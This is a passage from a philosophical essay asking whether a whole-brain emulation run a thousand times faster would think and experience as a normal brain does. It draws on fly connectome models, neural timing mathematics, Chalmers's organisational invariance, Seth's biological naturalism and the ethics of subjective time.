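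More complete wiring diagrams should leave modellers with less to invent. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports on a map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, that traces how the fly's central nervous system interacts with the rest of its body. The map suggests that many local circuits work together to coordinate behaviour, instead of a single centre controlling it. An emulation of the brain alone would omit these circuits, just as a human emulation without a spinal cord would omit what the cord had learned.

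In September 2026, another group of laboratories, including the Janelia Research Campus and Google Research, released a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system. Huxiu's *全球首个雄性果蝇完整神经连接图发布，数字果蝇进入游戏世界* (2026) reports that it covers more than 166,000 neurons and includes the nerve cord, so researchers can follow signals from the senses to the motor neurons. Within days, hobbyists were connecting it to video games. Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student, used a model based on the map to control a fly in *Minecraft*. Events in the game stimulated the model, and its activity influenced whether the fly flew, groomed itself or looked for food. Huxiu notes that such experiments combine the wiring with rules that people designed.

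Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose code he could find, and most lacked a complete loop from sensation to movement. A simulated fly that plays the rhythm game *Beat Saber* makes little use of what it sees. Its creator said that he had overtrained it on one piece of music and that it could not play others.

| Virtual fly | Taken from an animal | Added or trained | Behaviour |
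|---|---|---|---|
| Eon's fly | Wiring of a fly's brain | Simple neurons, link to the body | Stretching, grooming, drinking |
| "Digital sphinx" | Wiring of a worm's nervous system | Deep learning | Moving a fly's body |
| *Minecraft* fly | Wiring of a fly's brain and nerve cord | Hand-designed rules | Flying, grooming, seeking food |
| *Beat Saber* fly | Same wiring as the *Minecraft* fly | Training on one piece of music | Playing that piece |

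These models are weak evidence that anyone has reproduced a fly's mind, and they do not test the effects of speed. A better test of an embodied model would shuffle the connections in the brain, as Shiu and colleagues did, while leaving the body and its link to the brain unchanged. If the fly still groomed itself, the grooming would come mostly from the link rather than from the brain's wiring. An invented link would not in itself stop engineers from speeding up a virtual fly, but at s = 1,000 the fly would make the same mistakes a thousand times faster.

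### Whether a mind needs a living body

A living body constantly takes in matter and energy and uses them to rebuild itself, and it dies if it stops. Some philosophers and biologists regard this activity, metabolism, as part of what a mind is. In one version of this view, Cosmelli and Thompson hypothesize that consciousness requires a whole living system, which regulates both the flow of matter and energy through itself and its interactions with the outside world.

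They are writing about a living brain in a vat and do not discuss computer models, but it is hard to see how an emulation could satisfy this requirement. When an emulated woman eats a simulated apple, the program raises a number that represents her blood glucose. The apple does not power the computer, which would draw the same electricity if she starved. Modelling each of her cells or molecules would describe metabolism more accurately, but the computer would still not be digesting anything. Enlarging z therefore cannot answer this claim, unlike the others about bodies.

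If metabolism affects behaviour only through its consequences, such as hunger or tiredness, a detailed model can include those consequences and accelerate them. If a mind requires metabolism itself, the emulation could still produce the same output at every speed, but it would not be a mind at s = 1 or at s = 1,000. It might still count as a speed superintelligence, because Bostrom defines the term by what a system can do. Engineers could not make a fast mind by heating a living brain instead, because heat disturbs the relative timing of its reactions.

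Clark's view is hard to reconcile with this requirement. If a sheet of paper can be part of somebody's thinking, then part of a mind need not be alive, and Clark sees no good reason for the mind to end where metabolism does. Another disagreement is over whether self-maintenance needs living tissue. *Glamour muscles* (2023) defines embodiment as the continual renegotiation of a body's function, design and integrity, including active resistance to destruction. A robot that merely walks around may have little of this, and a program that cannot move through physical space might have more under the right conditions.

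An emulation could meet this standard more easily than the demand for metabolism, but doing so might limit its speed. If the body it has to maintain is virtual, that maintenance can run at any s. If the body is the computer itself, the emulation has to secure electricity and replace worn parts in the physical world. At s = 10,000, it would wait 27 subjective years for a processor that takes a day to arrive.

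## Thinking that depends on timing

Critics are right that thought depends on timing, but this counts against acceleration only where the timing is absolute. Relative timing is the order of events in a system and the ratios between its intervals, and uniform acceleration preserves both. Most of the durations that matter inside a brain are relative, because they matter by being longer or shorter than others in the same brain. Absolute timing consists of durations set by something outside the accelerated system, such as the length of a day or the delivery time of a new processor, which stays the same however fast the customer thinks.

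### How brains use time

When something brushes across a fingertip, the order in which the touch neurons fire indicates the direction of movement. Speeding up every neuron by the same factor cannot change that order.

Many neurons also fire at a particular point, or phase, of a rhythm shared with their neighbours. In a rat's hippocampus, a region involved in navigation and memory, one such rhythm repeats about eight times a second. Some neurons there fire only when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings, and they fire earlier in each successive cycle as the rat crosses that part, so the phase carries information about the rat's position. An impulse a quarter of a cycle after the rhythm's peak comes 31 ms after it. At s = 1,000, the rhythm repeats 8,000 times a second and the impulse comes 31 microseconds after the peak, which is still a quarter of a cycle.

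Impulses also take time to travel along nerve fibres. A neuron's rate of change therefore depends on what other neurons did a little earlier, and the brain's equation needs a term for the past:

dx/dt = f(x(t), x(t − d)),

where d is the delay. (The input is left out here for simplicity.) The fast history xₛ(t) = x(st) then obeys

dxₛ/dt = s · f(xₛ(t), xₛ(t − d/s)).

The path stays the same as long as every delay shrinks from d to d/s. In an emulation this happens automatically, because the program stores a delay as a number of steps. A delay of 5 ms is 50 steps of 0.1 ms, however fast the machine runs them.

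Delays also make the senses lag behind events. As Hogendoorn (2021) explains, a moving object keeps moving while signals about its position pass through the nervous system, so the information is out of date when it arrives. If the delay is 100 ms, a ball flying at 10 metres a second moves a metre in that time. In a virtual world at s = 1,000, the delay is 0.1 ms of outside time, but the ball covers 10 kilometres per outside second, so it still moves a metre during the delay.

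Learning depends on time too. In a common model, a synapse grows stronger if its signal arrives shortly before the receiving neuron fires, and the change is

A · e^(−gap/τ).

If the signal arrives shortly after the neuron fires, the synapse weakens by a similar amount. The constant τ, typically tens of milliseconds, sets the width of the window in which timing matters. Suppose A is 1% and τ is 20 ms.

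| Window, τ | Gap between signal and firing | Change in strength |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 10 ms | +0.61% |
| 20 µs | 10 µs | +0.61% |
| 20 µs | 10 ms | 0 |
| 20 ms | 10 µs | +1.00% |

At s = 1,000 the window shrinks to 20 microseconds, but the gaps between a signal arriving and the neuron firing shrink too, so the synapse changes by the same amount. The last two rows show what happens if only one of them shrinks. If only the window does, the synapse never changes. If only the gaps do, short and long gaps change the synapse by almost the same amount. A window of 20 ms lasts 20 subjective seconds at s = 1,000, so a signal that came a whole subjective second before the neuron fired would still strengthen the synapse by 0.95%.

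### Timekeepers outside the simulation

Speeding up an emulation causes problems when something outside the simulation keeps the time. In each case, engineers can try to move the timekeeper inside the simulation, but sometimes they lose something when they do.

Clocks are the easiest to move into the emulation. If an emulated woman at s = 1,000 takes a break whenever a clock in the computer room strikes the hour, she will work for almost six subjective weeks between breaks. A clock on her virtual wall solves this, but she then loses track of the outside date and will need the computer-room clock for any appointment with somebody outside. The software might also contain a less obvious clock. If a programmer timed her heartbeat at one beat per second by the computer's own clock, her heart would beat only once every 17 subjective minutes or so. Timing it by counting steps of the emulation would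 avoid the problem without any drawback.

Daylight is slightly harder to handle. The human body has an internal daily rhythm, which runs on chemical cycles inside cells and usually takes a little longer than 24 hours. Morning light keeps it in step with the sun. The chemical cycles are part of the brain and body models, so they speed up with everything else in the emulation, but the real sun doesn't. If she saw the sun through a camera at s = 1,000, twelve hours of daylight would last 500 subjective days, and her rhythm would drift without correction. A virtual sun that rises every 86.4 seconds of outside time would keep it steady. At that speed, she could hardly share a day or a season with people outside, with or without the virtual sun.

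A skill with real objects depends on gravity, which nobody can speed up. A juggler who throws a ball half a metre up has 0.64 seconds before it returns to her hand. If an emulated juggler running at s = 1,000 controlled robot arms in the physical world, the same throw would give her almost 11 subjective minutes. To get the ball back after the usual 0.64 subjective seconds, she would have to throw it half a micrometre high, because the height of a throw is proportional to the square of its duration. Virtual balls in virtual gravity would restore her timing, but to use her skill on real balls she would have to slow down to s = 1.

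Changing a deadline that other people set to match an emulation's speed may defeat its purpose. Suppose a court gives the emulated woman 30 days to appeal. At s = 1,000, that gives her 82 subjective years. A deadline of 30 subjective days would expire after 43 minutes outside, before her lawyer in the physical world had read the judgment. If the court, the lawyer and the other side were all emulations at the same speed, the 43-minute deadline would work as usual.

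The extra time can change what she decides. The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf describes Decision Field Theory in *The Place of Time in Cognition*. This model, by the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend, represents a choice as a series of comparisons between the possible consequences of each option. Each comparison takes time h and shifts the person's preferences a little. If h is 0.2 seconds and she has 10 seconds to choose, she can make 50 comparisons. At s = 1,000, with the deadline still 10 seconds of outside time, she can make 50,000 and may end up preferring a different option. If the deadline shrinks by the same factor as h, she can again make 50.

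So engineers can safely move a timekeeper inside the emulation if the mind needs only a regular signal from it, but not without loss if the mind has to stay synchronized with people or objects outside.

### The dynamical view of the mind

Some cognitive scientists think that no account of the mind as a digital computer can be adequate, because timing is too central to thought. In their 1995 essay "It's About Time", Tim van Gelder and Robert Port argued that thinking is a continuous process in which brain, body and world all change together. On this dynamical view, a mind should be described with differential equations rather than with programs that move from one symbol to the next. Port (2002), in *The Dynamical Systems Hypothesis in Cognitive Science*, traces part of the view's inspiration to the success of such equations in describing single neurons. An emulation that included membrane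 currents would solve equations of the same kind, so the dynamical view and the time-scaling argument start from similar mathematics.

Van Gelder's main example, in "What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?" (1995), is the governor James Watt used to keep a steam engine at a steady speed. Bechtel explains how it works in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise. A linkage then partly closes the steam valve, and the engine slows. When the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens. The arms' height and the engine's speed affect each other continuously, so the governor has no separate steps for measuring the speed and calculating a correction.

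Let θ be the angle of the arms from the vertical and ω the speed of the engine. In van Gelder's account the angle obeys

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − q · dθ/dt,

where nω is the speed of the spindle, g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and q represents friction at the hinges. The spin pushes the arms outwards, gravity pulls them down, and friction stops them from swinging forever. A second equation makes the engine's speed change with the valve, and therefore with θ. If the arms are half a metre long, they settle at 45 degrees when the spindle turns 50 times a minute and at 60 degrees when it turns 60 times a minute. Below about 42 turns a minute they hang straight down.

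Now suppose that a computer simulates both the governor and the engine at s = 1,000. By an outside clock, the spindle turns 50,000 times a minute. The equation still holds if the gravity term is s² times as large and the friction coefficient is s times as large. Nobody has to enter these values, because the program keeps gravity at 9.81 m/s² in simulated time and completes each simulated second in a millisecond. The arms settle at 45 degrees as before.

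The fast simulated governor fails when it is connected to a real engine. If each turn of the real spindle produces one turn of the simulated one, 50 real turns a minute become only 0.05 turns per simulated minute, so the arms hang down and the valve opens fully. The engine would race, and the arms would not start to rise until the real spindle passed 42,000 turns a minute.

Engineers could get round this by sending the governor the engine's speed as a number and having the program turn the simulated spindle at 50 turns per simulated minute. The arms would then settle at the right angle, but if they normally took two seconds, they would now take two milliseconds. The engine might run more smoothly, but its speed would vary over time differently than with an ordinary governor. With a governor at s = 0.001, the arms would take 33 minutes to settle, and the engine could race long before the valve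 closed.

Van Gelder and Bechtel disagree about whether the governor contains representations, but this makes no difference to acceleration, because both accept the same equations. Van Gelder argued that nothing in the governor merely stands for something else, so a system can behave intelligently without internal representations. Bechtel replies that the valve can do its job only if the angle of the arms stands in for the speed of the engine. That the speed could be sent as a number seems to favour Bechtel. Bechtel also points out that two coupled systems can be treated as one. The derivation does this when it combines brain and world into a single state, so the close coupling that dynamicists emphasise is a reason to accelerate both together.

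### Whether thought needs real time

Van Gelder and Port's central premise is that "[c]ognitive processes always unfold in real time". Weiskopf distinguishes two readings of this. On one, a mind passes through a different mental state at practically every instant, so a program with discrete steps must miss infinitely many of them. Weiskopf replies that a physical change need not be a mental one. Within a fraction of a second, molecules drift across synapses and muscle fibres contract imperceptibly, yet the person may still be thinking the same thing. Van Gelder and Port give the example of tennis, which seems to require responses as finely graded as the movements of the ball. Weiskopf answers that a player needs to tell those movements apart only well enough to play. He adds that nerve impulses are all-or-nothing signals, probably in part because finer gradations would get lost in a noisy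 nerve fibre.

If Weiskopf is wrong and thought requires a true continuum, a digital emulation would lack it even at s = 1. The continuous equations themselves scale without any problem.

The more modest reading is that how long mental processes take affects how well they work, and Weiskopf accepts this. For instance, a listener has to make sense of one sentence before too many more arrive. But this limit depends only on how fast the listener processes speech relative to how fast the speaker talks. If both speeds increase a thousandfold, the listener keeps up exactly as well as before.

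Defenders of the computer model sometimes claim more than acceleration requires. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, as Weiskopf reports, held that duration is a property of the physical system that carries out a thought, not of the type of thought. Dividing 256 by 16 would be the same mental process whether it took a second or a microsecond. In a Turing machine, time is only the order of states, so it makes no sense to ask how long the machine spent in its 209th state. The time-scaling argument, however, is compatible with durations being essential to thought, as long as only their ratios matter. A dynamicist can therefore accept it without accepting that the brain is a digital computer.

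An experiment by the neuroscientist Scott Kelso, which dynamicists often cite, shows why ratios may be enough. Kelso asked people to move their two index fingers back and forth in time with a metronome. At low speeds they could move the fingers either in step or in opposition, but above a certain speed they suddenly shifted to a strong preference for one pattern. Suppose the shift comes at two cycles a second and the metronome beats three times a second. For an emulated woman at s = 1,000 with a virtual metronome, both rates would rise a thousandfold, to 2,000 cycles and 3,000 beats per outside second, so her fingers would shift as usual. With a real metronome, she would hear a beat every five and a half subjective minutes, and her fingers would never shift.

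A dynamicist who rejects acceleration even in a closed virtual world would have to say that a mental process depends on how many milliseconds it actually takes. Weiskopf warns that if mental processes depend on extremely fine details of timing, different individuals are unlikely to share them. The insulation of nerve fibres in the frontal cortex continues to develop up to adolescence and speeds up some tasks. If exact durations matter, a child and an adult who do the same sum might therefore be having different kinds of thought.

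### Speeding up only part of a brain

An emulated brain's processes keep the same speeds relative to one another only if they all speed up by the same factor. If an engineer sped up the neurons but left the hormones, the need for sleep or the slower forms of learning at their natural rates, the result would be a different mind. This could happen by accident if the slow processes ran in a separate program that used an outside clock.

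Memory shows how large the effect could be. Newly strengthened synapses tend to fade unless slower chemical processes stabilise them. Let a be the rate at which a new change fades and b the rate at which it becomes permanent. If both rates are constant, the share of changes that last is

b/(a + b).

With illustrative rates of a = 1/3 per hour and b = 1/6 per hour, the share of changes that last is b/(a + b), or one in three. Multiplying both rates by s makes the share sb/(sa + sb), which is still one in three because s cancels.

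| Fading | Stabilising | Share that lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Natural speed | Natural speed | 33% |
| 1,000 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast | 33% |
| Twice as fast | Natural speed | 20% |
| 1,000 times as fast | Natural speed | 0.05% |
| Natural speed | 1,000 times as fast | 99.8% |

If the fading alone sped up a thousandfold, the emulated woman would form almost no lasting memories. Even a twofold speedup would make her lose two-fifths of the memories she would otherwise have kept. If the stabilising alone sped up a thousandfold, she would keep nearly everything, including trivial details that most people soon forget. As with a fast brain in slow surroundings, the mismatch would change which mental states she goes through, not just their speed.

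The need for sleep builds up while a person is awake, and after about 16 hours most people are ready for bed. If it built up at its natural rate while the rest of her brain ran at s = 1,000, she would stay alert for 667 subjective days. She would then need eight outside hours to recover, or 333 subjective days. Engineers might remove the need for sleep altogether, but if sleep also helps to consolidate memories, they would have to reproduce that effect some other way.

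### Physical effects that the model omits

Neurons affect one another through electric fields as well as synapses. An active neuron drives currents through the surrounding fluid, and the resulting field slightly changes the voltage of its neighbours. A model that contains only neurons and synapses leaves out this effect.

The neuron in the earlier example fires at 15 mV above rest and receives two pulses of 10 mV each. If the pulses come 15 ms apart, its voltage peaks at 14.7 mV and it doesn't fire. If a field from nearby cells in the living brain adds 0.5 mV at the right moment, the total reaches 15.2 mV and the neuron fires. An emulation without fields misses this spike at s = 1. At s = 1,000 the pulses come 15 microseconds apart, but the simulated voltage still peaks at 14.7 mV, so the emulation misses the same spike because it lacks the field, whatever its speed.

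Sandberg and Bostrom give a similar example from computing. A program that emulates a computer can usually ignore the electronics, but it may have to simulate them in detail to reproduce an analogue video effect. If electric fields turn out to matter, modellers can add them to the state x, like any other missing detail, and calculate them from the currents at every step.

### Which timing objections concern acceleration

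If a timing objection would already apply at s = 1 in the same surroundings, it is not about acceleration.

| Objection | At s = 1 | At s = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the wrong delays or learning windows | Applies | Applies in the same way |
| Thought requires a true continuum of states | Applies | Applies in the same way |
| The model leaves out electric fields | Applies | Applies in the same way |
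| The mind relies on an outside clock, daylight or deadline | Does not apply | Applies |
| The mind handles real objects under real gravity | Does not apply | Applies |
| Some processes in the brain stay at their natural rate | Does not apply | Applies |

The first three objections could rule out an emulation even at normal speed. The other three arise from a mismatch between rates, so they would also apply to a slow emulation. At s = 0.1, the woman with 30 days to appeal would have only three subjective days.

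## Whether a faster emulation would have the same experience

Suppose the emulated woman burns her tongue on virtual tea and says that it hurts. If the time-scaling argument is sound, she says so at the same point in her subjective day at s = 1 and at s = 1,000. But the argument does not establish that she feels pain at either speed, because its equations describe voltages, synapses and outputs and have no term for experience. In the philosopher Thomas Nagel's terms, a being has experience, or is conscious, if there is something it is like to be that being.

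The derivation shows that the fast run produces the same output as the slow run and also passes through the same internal states in the same order. The two runs can therefore differ in experience only if experience depends on something besides that sequence, such as how quickly the states follow one another. Asking the woman would not help, because her answers are outputs and will match either way. Chalmers (2014) points out in *Mind Uploading* that nobody has a "consciousness meter" to settle the matter directly.

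### Experience and organisation

Chalmers thinks experience depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers 1995) defines a system's functional organisation by listing its components, the possible states of each, and the rules by which each component's state depends on inputs and on the previous states of all the components. Under his principle of organisational invariance, if a system has experiences, any other system that has the same organisation and is in the corresponding state has experiences exactly like them. The description of the organisation must be detailed enough to determine the system's behaviour, which for a brain probably means describing individual neurons.

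His main argument imagines surgeons replacing one of his neurons with a silicon chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did. They replace a neighbouring neuron, then another, until only chips remain. The organisation never changes, so he behaves throughout as he would have without the surgery. If the final, all-silicon system has no experience, his experience must have either vanished at a single replacement or faded over many.

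If experience vanished suddenly as a brain's neurons were replaced one by one, replacing a single neuron could switch a whole field of experience on or off. Surgeons could divide that replacement into smaller steps, until replacing a few molecules had the same effect. Chalmers knows of no fundamental law of nature with a jump like that.

If it faded, there must be a system halfway along whose experience is faint. Chalmers calls this system Joe and puts him at a basketball game. Joe sees pale pink where Chalmers would see bright red, and feels a slight twinge instead of a throbbing headache. Yet Joe exclaims over the vivid uniforms and believes what he says, because his brain works as it did before. He is rational, attentive and conscious, but wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this much harder to believe than the alternative, which is that the chips preserve experience.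 (He calls the scenario "fading qualia"; qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.)

The philosopher John Searle suggested that someone in Joe's position might know the truth but have no control over his voice. He would want to cry out that he was going blind, but would hear himself calmly describe a red object. Chalmers answers that this horrified thought would have to appear somewhere in the brain's activity, and it can't, because that activity is the same as before.

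A related thought experiment concerns whether silicon could produce a different kind of experience, such as blue in place of red. In it, surgeons install a silicon copy of part of Chalmers's visual system beside the original, with a switch between them. If the silicon did produce a different experience, each flip would change how he experiences the apple on his desk, from red to blue or back, and he would notice nothing, even while staring at it.

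Anil Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) reports the philosopher Ned Block's objection that such arguments assume what they set out to prove, and adds that an experience can change without the person experiencing a change. *On Chalmers' "principle of organizational invariance" and his "dancing qualia"* likewise allows that the principle may be true but denies that the thought experiments support it. Chalmers claims only that rejecting the principle has implausible consequences, not that he has proved it, and the consequences are implausible. People often miss changes when their attention is elsewhere, but rejecting the principle would mean that Joe is wrong about a headache he is attending to.

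### Whether organisation includes speed

In Chalmers's definition, a component's state depends on previous states, which fixes the order of changes but not how long they take. On a literal reading, an emulation at s = 1,000 has the same organisation as one at s = 1, so the principle implies that their experiences are the same.

Chalmers notes that his argument does not quite establish this conclusion. An ordinary brain would not work normally if surgeons put in a circuit that ran a thousand times too fast. They could repeat the experiment on a brain that ran at the circuit's speed, but this would not compare the two speeds. Chalmers therefore concedes that a change of speed might invert qualia, though he thinks it would be "quite arbitrary" if speed could do this when nothing else could.

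The argument can be applied to speed without mixing fast and slow parts. Suppose an emulated woman in a closed virtual world has experience at s = 1. Engineers speed up both her and her world by 1% at a time, and s passes 1,000 after 695 steps. If she has no experience at that speed, her experience must have vanished between two speeds 1% apart or faded along the way. If it faded, she might see pale pink at s = 32, about halfway through the steps, while sincerely describing a bright red tomato. She would then be in Joe's position, although nobody had replaced any part of her.

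The switch also has a counterpart, in which engineers run her at s = 1 for one subjective second, at s = 1,000 for the next, and so on. Her brain would pass through the same states as at a constant speed. If speed turned red into blue, her experience of the tomato would switch between the two colours every subjective second without her noticing. Chalmers limits his own switch to a small part of the brain, because replacing half the brain might create a new person. A change of speed replaces no part of the brain, so engineers could go from s = 1 to s = 1,000 in one step.

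This closes much of the gap that Chalmers left, but it assumes that attentive people notice large changes in their experience, which Block rejects. It also doesn't work against someone who denies that the emulation had any experience at s = 1.

Chalmers's examples involve very large changes of speed. He extends his argument to a brain whose neurons are tiny people, who then take over one another's jobs until one person does all the work using written records. By his principle, the person and paper together would still have experiences. A spiking model of the human brain needs an estimated 10¹⁸ operations for each second of brain activity, so a person doing one operation a second would take about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe, to produce one second of experience. If this seems absurd, the reason is probably the paper more than the slowness, because the same system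 would probably seem hardly more conscious if the person worked fast enough to keep up with a living brain.

### Continuous time

Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, gives the main reason to think that timing matters to experience itself. In the standard kind of computation, he writes, only the order of the steps matters. Noema's *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* quotes him as later saying that there could be "a microsecond or a million years" between two steps of the same algorithm. Brains are different because living cells must constantly resist decay, which ties their activity to continuous physical time. He adds that experience also seems to flow rather than jump from one state to the next.

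The time-scaling argument relies on Seth's point about algorithms, but Seth uses that point against all digital minds. Suppose an engineer makes each step of an emulation, which simulates 0.1 milliseconds of brain activity, take exactly 0.1 milliseconds to run, so that the emulation keeps pace with a living brain. The engineer could still pause it for a year between two steps without changing the algorithm. If the possibility of such a pause rules out experience at s = 1,000, it also rules it out at s = 1.

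A defender of digital minds can reply that a running program is more than an algorithm, because it runs on a particular machine in which currents change continuously and every step takes a definite time. A remaining difference is that a computer can stop between steps without harm, whereas a brain without oxygen dies within minutes. But it isn't obvious why experience should require this vulnerability. The apparent flow of experience doesn't settle the question either, because a faithful emulation would also report that its experience flowed.

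Analogue hardware can run in continuous time at faster than natural speed. The chip that ran the simulated bee works continuously at s = 1,000, with no steps to pause between. A whole-brain emulation built this way would meet Seth's demand for continuous physical time. A living creature scaled as Dyson proposed would go further, because its metabolism would speed up too. A series of such creatures, each 1% faster than the last, could replace the emulation in the argument from small steps. The series would begin with a being that everyone agrees is conscious, but the rest of it may be physically impossible.

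Seth also lists "fine-grained timing relations" among the features of brains that computation may not capture. If these are relations between one neural event and another, uniform acceleration preserves them. He also discusses "mortal computation", the idea that what a brain computes may be inseparable from the material that does the computing. If so, engineers could not emulate a mind at any speed, because there would be no separate program to move to another processor.

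Seth distinguishes simulating a process from bringing it about. "Nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer," he writes. Chalmers agrees about rain, but replies that simulating some things does produce the real thing, since a simulated computer is a computer. They disagree about whether consciousness is more like rain or like a computer in this respect. Speed doesn't affect this disagreement, because a simulated storm produces no real rain at any speed.

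### Brain rhythms and replies to Seth

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith looks for the physical basis of experience in the brain's electrical rhythms. In *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, he argues that artificial hardware is unlikely to reproduce them. He acknowledges that the rhythms might be a by-product, like the hum of an old computer (Godfrey-Smith, 2026), or might keep brain activity under control without contributing to what a person thinks or feels. He admits that it is not easy to show that they do more.

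Even a digital emulation that models these rhythms contains only numbers representing an electrical oscillation, not the oscillation itself. This is true at both s = 1 and s = 1,000, so Godfrey-Smith's objection applies to digital minds at any speed.

Speed might matter for an analogue emulation, because it could have real oscillations. Seth mentions theories that link consciousness to neurons firing together in the gamma band, at around 40 cycles a second. At s = 1,000, these oscillations would run at 40,000 cycles a second. If experience required 40 cycles per second of outside time, the fast emulation would lack it, which would be a real objection to acceleration. But the emulation would still meet the requirement if neurons only had to fire in step. Observations of living brains cannot easily show which is required, because the synchrony and the frequency occur together and nobody has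 observed a brain with every rhythm sped up a thousandfold.

Godfrey-Smith agrees with Seth that life matters to consciousness, but rejects Seth's argument connecting experience with the way organisms minimise errors in predicting what they will sense. *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction* (Godfrey-Smith, 2025) uses the male funnel-web spider as a counterexample. The spider can live for years in its den with few surprises, but must go out to mate. A spider that always avoided surprise would leave no offspring, so action cannot exist only to make sensations predictable.

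Others doubt that life is what separates systems that can be conscious from those that can't. Kleiner observes in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. The analogue chip, for example, has continuous dynamics. *Diverse Intelligence*, another response to Seth, considers hybrids of evolved and engineered material and concludes that nobody is likely to find convincing limits on what can support consciousness. *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* argues that it is often unclear which property computers are supposed to lack, or why it matters. These replies defend artificial minds in general, so they support fast and slow emulations equally.

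### Zuboff's scattered brain

Uniform acceleration disturbs a brain's timing very little compared with what happens in Arnold Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* (1981). In this philosophical short story, scientists keep a young man's brain alive in a bath and stimulate it to produce the activity of pleasant experiences. A drunken watchman accidentally splits the brain in two. The scientists plan to connect the halves with wires, until somebody points out that signals would take slightly longer to cross while the rest of the brain ran at its usual speed. The pattern would be garbled. (They could have slowed the rest of the brain by the same factor, which would have given the whole brain a single value of s below 1.)

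Instead, the scientists attach each half of the brain to a device that plays it the impulses the other half would have sent. The halves no longer affect each other, so the scientists can keep them in separate laboratories. Soon they see no reason to run both halves on the same day. At each stage, a colleague named Cassander worries that experience may need whatever they have just given up. The others ask how the brain could know the difference.

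Ten centuries later, every neuron has its own bath and attendant. The attendants have gone back to firing the neurons in the right order and at the right times, though none of them can say why this matters. Then one of them, Spoilar, concludes from the old reasoning that if position, causal connection and timing are all irrelevant, one neuron of each type, firing once, would be enough for every possible experience. Neurons of every type already fire in everybody's head, so the project is pointless. And if experience requires so little, nobody's experiences are good evidence that he has a brain at all.

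| Arrangement | Do neurons still affect one another? | Relative timing |
|---|---|---|
| Halves joined by slow wires | Yes | Slightly disturbed |
| Halves fed by devices, at the same time | Not between halves | Kept |
| Halves run on different days | Not between halves | Kept only within each half |
| Every neuron in its own bath | No | Kept |
| One neuron of each type, fired once | No | Lost |
| Emulation at s = 1,000 | Yes | Kept |

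Most readers will want to say that the experience is lost at some step in the scientists' procedure. The introduction of the devices is a good candidate, because a neuron that follows a script no longer depends on the other neurons, and Chalmers's organisation is lost. Readers who care more about timing might choose the step where the halves run on different days. An emulation at s = 1,000 keeps both the causal connections and the relative timing, so neither reason applies to it.

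But the story does undermine one defence of acceleration, the argument that a uniform speedup leaves the experience of a virtual world's inhabitants unchanged because they cannot notice it. The scientists reason in the same way each time they ask how the brain could know that anything had changed, and they reach an absurd conclusion. A better defence is that each state of the fast emulation still causes the next, as it did at s = 1.

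A digital emulation does resemble the scattered brain in one respect. A processor updates the emulated neurons one after another, so two neurons that fire at the same instant in the emulation may do so at different moments of outside time. The causal connections survive because the processor finishes all these updates before starting the next step. If experience required neurons to be active at the same moment of outside time, such an emulation would have no experience at any speed.

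### Felt duration

Even if the fast emulation has experiences of the same kind as at s = 1, how much experience an outside hour contains is a separate question. At s = 1,000, the woman would go through almost 42 subjective days in that hour and remember them as such, with meals, quarrels and nights of sleep. If every state brings the experience it would have brought at natural speed, the hour contains a thousand hours of experience.

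The emulation runs through all 42 days, unlike a film that tells the story of a century in two hours by leaving out nearly all of it. A sceptic might compare the two to argue that she only seems to have had 42 days, but the comparison ignores this difference.

How to count this time matters most when the experience is good or bad. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) propose a principle of the subjective rate of time, under which subjective duration is what counts whenever the duration of an experience matters morally in itself. Suppose the emulated woman at s = 1,000 and a man outside have equally bad headaches, and a doctor can treat only one at a time. A ten-minute wait would mean ten minutes of pain for the man but almost a subjective week of it for the woman, so on this principle the doctor should treat her first.

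The best argument for the principle compares two runs of the same day in an emulated woman's life. At s = 1 she has a toothache for two hours. At s = 1,000 the toothache takes 7.2 seconds of outside time, but she has the same thoughts, tries the same remedies and misses the same concert. If outside time were what counted, engineers could relieve almost all her pain by speeding up the computer, although she would complain just as much. They could also make a holiday a thousand times better by running it at s = 0.001, although she would come home with the same memories. *The subject in subjective time* describes the intuition in favour of subjective time as very strong when the two measures differ greatly.

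In *Welfare and felt duration*, Mogensen (2023) grants that it is intuitive to think an experience's subjective duration, rather than its objective duration, affects how good or bad it is for the person having it, because it seems natural to judge how well a life goes from the perspective of the person living it. But he argues that no known account of what subjective duration is makes this claim plausible.

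Three candidate definitions of subjective duration each have an implausible consequence. If it is how long an experience seems to have lasted, a drug that made patients underestimate the length of an operation would shorten their pain, even if they had felt every minute. If it is the number of separate moments a mind can distinguish, a person unusually good at seeing lights flicker would suffer more from a steady headache. If it is the amount of computation, an emulation with steps of 0.05 milliseconds would have twice the pain of one with steps of 0.1 milliseconds, because it does twice as many calculations per subjective second, but shortening the steps should not double its pain.

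Someone who prefers to measure pain by outside time can say that a pain is an event like any other, and that an event lasting 7.2 seconds is short however much the sufferer thinks during it. A longer pain is worse than a shorter one if everything else is equal, but that condition isn't met in the two runs of the toothache, because the woman's thoughts, heartbeat and attempts to get relief speed up with the pain.

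Whole emulations are an easier case than comparisons between animals. A fly might see a thousand times as many flickers as another creature but learn no faster, so how fast it lives would depend on which process is measured. In a uniformly accelerated emulation, every process speeds up by the same factor, s. This makes subjective time easy to measure but does not explain why it should matter morally, so Mogensen's challenge stands. Even so, the alternative has stranger consequences here, because the badness of the toothache would then depend on a processor setting that changes nothing the woman thinks, does or remembers.

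The stakes grow with s. If a fault left an emulation in pain at s = 10,000 and nobody checked the computer for eight hours of outside time, the pain would last about nine subjective years.

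## How fast an emulation could physically run

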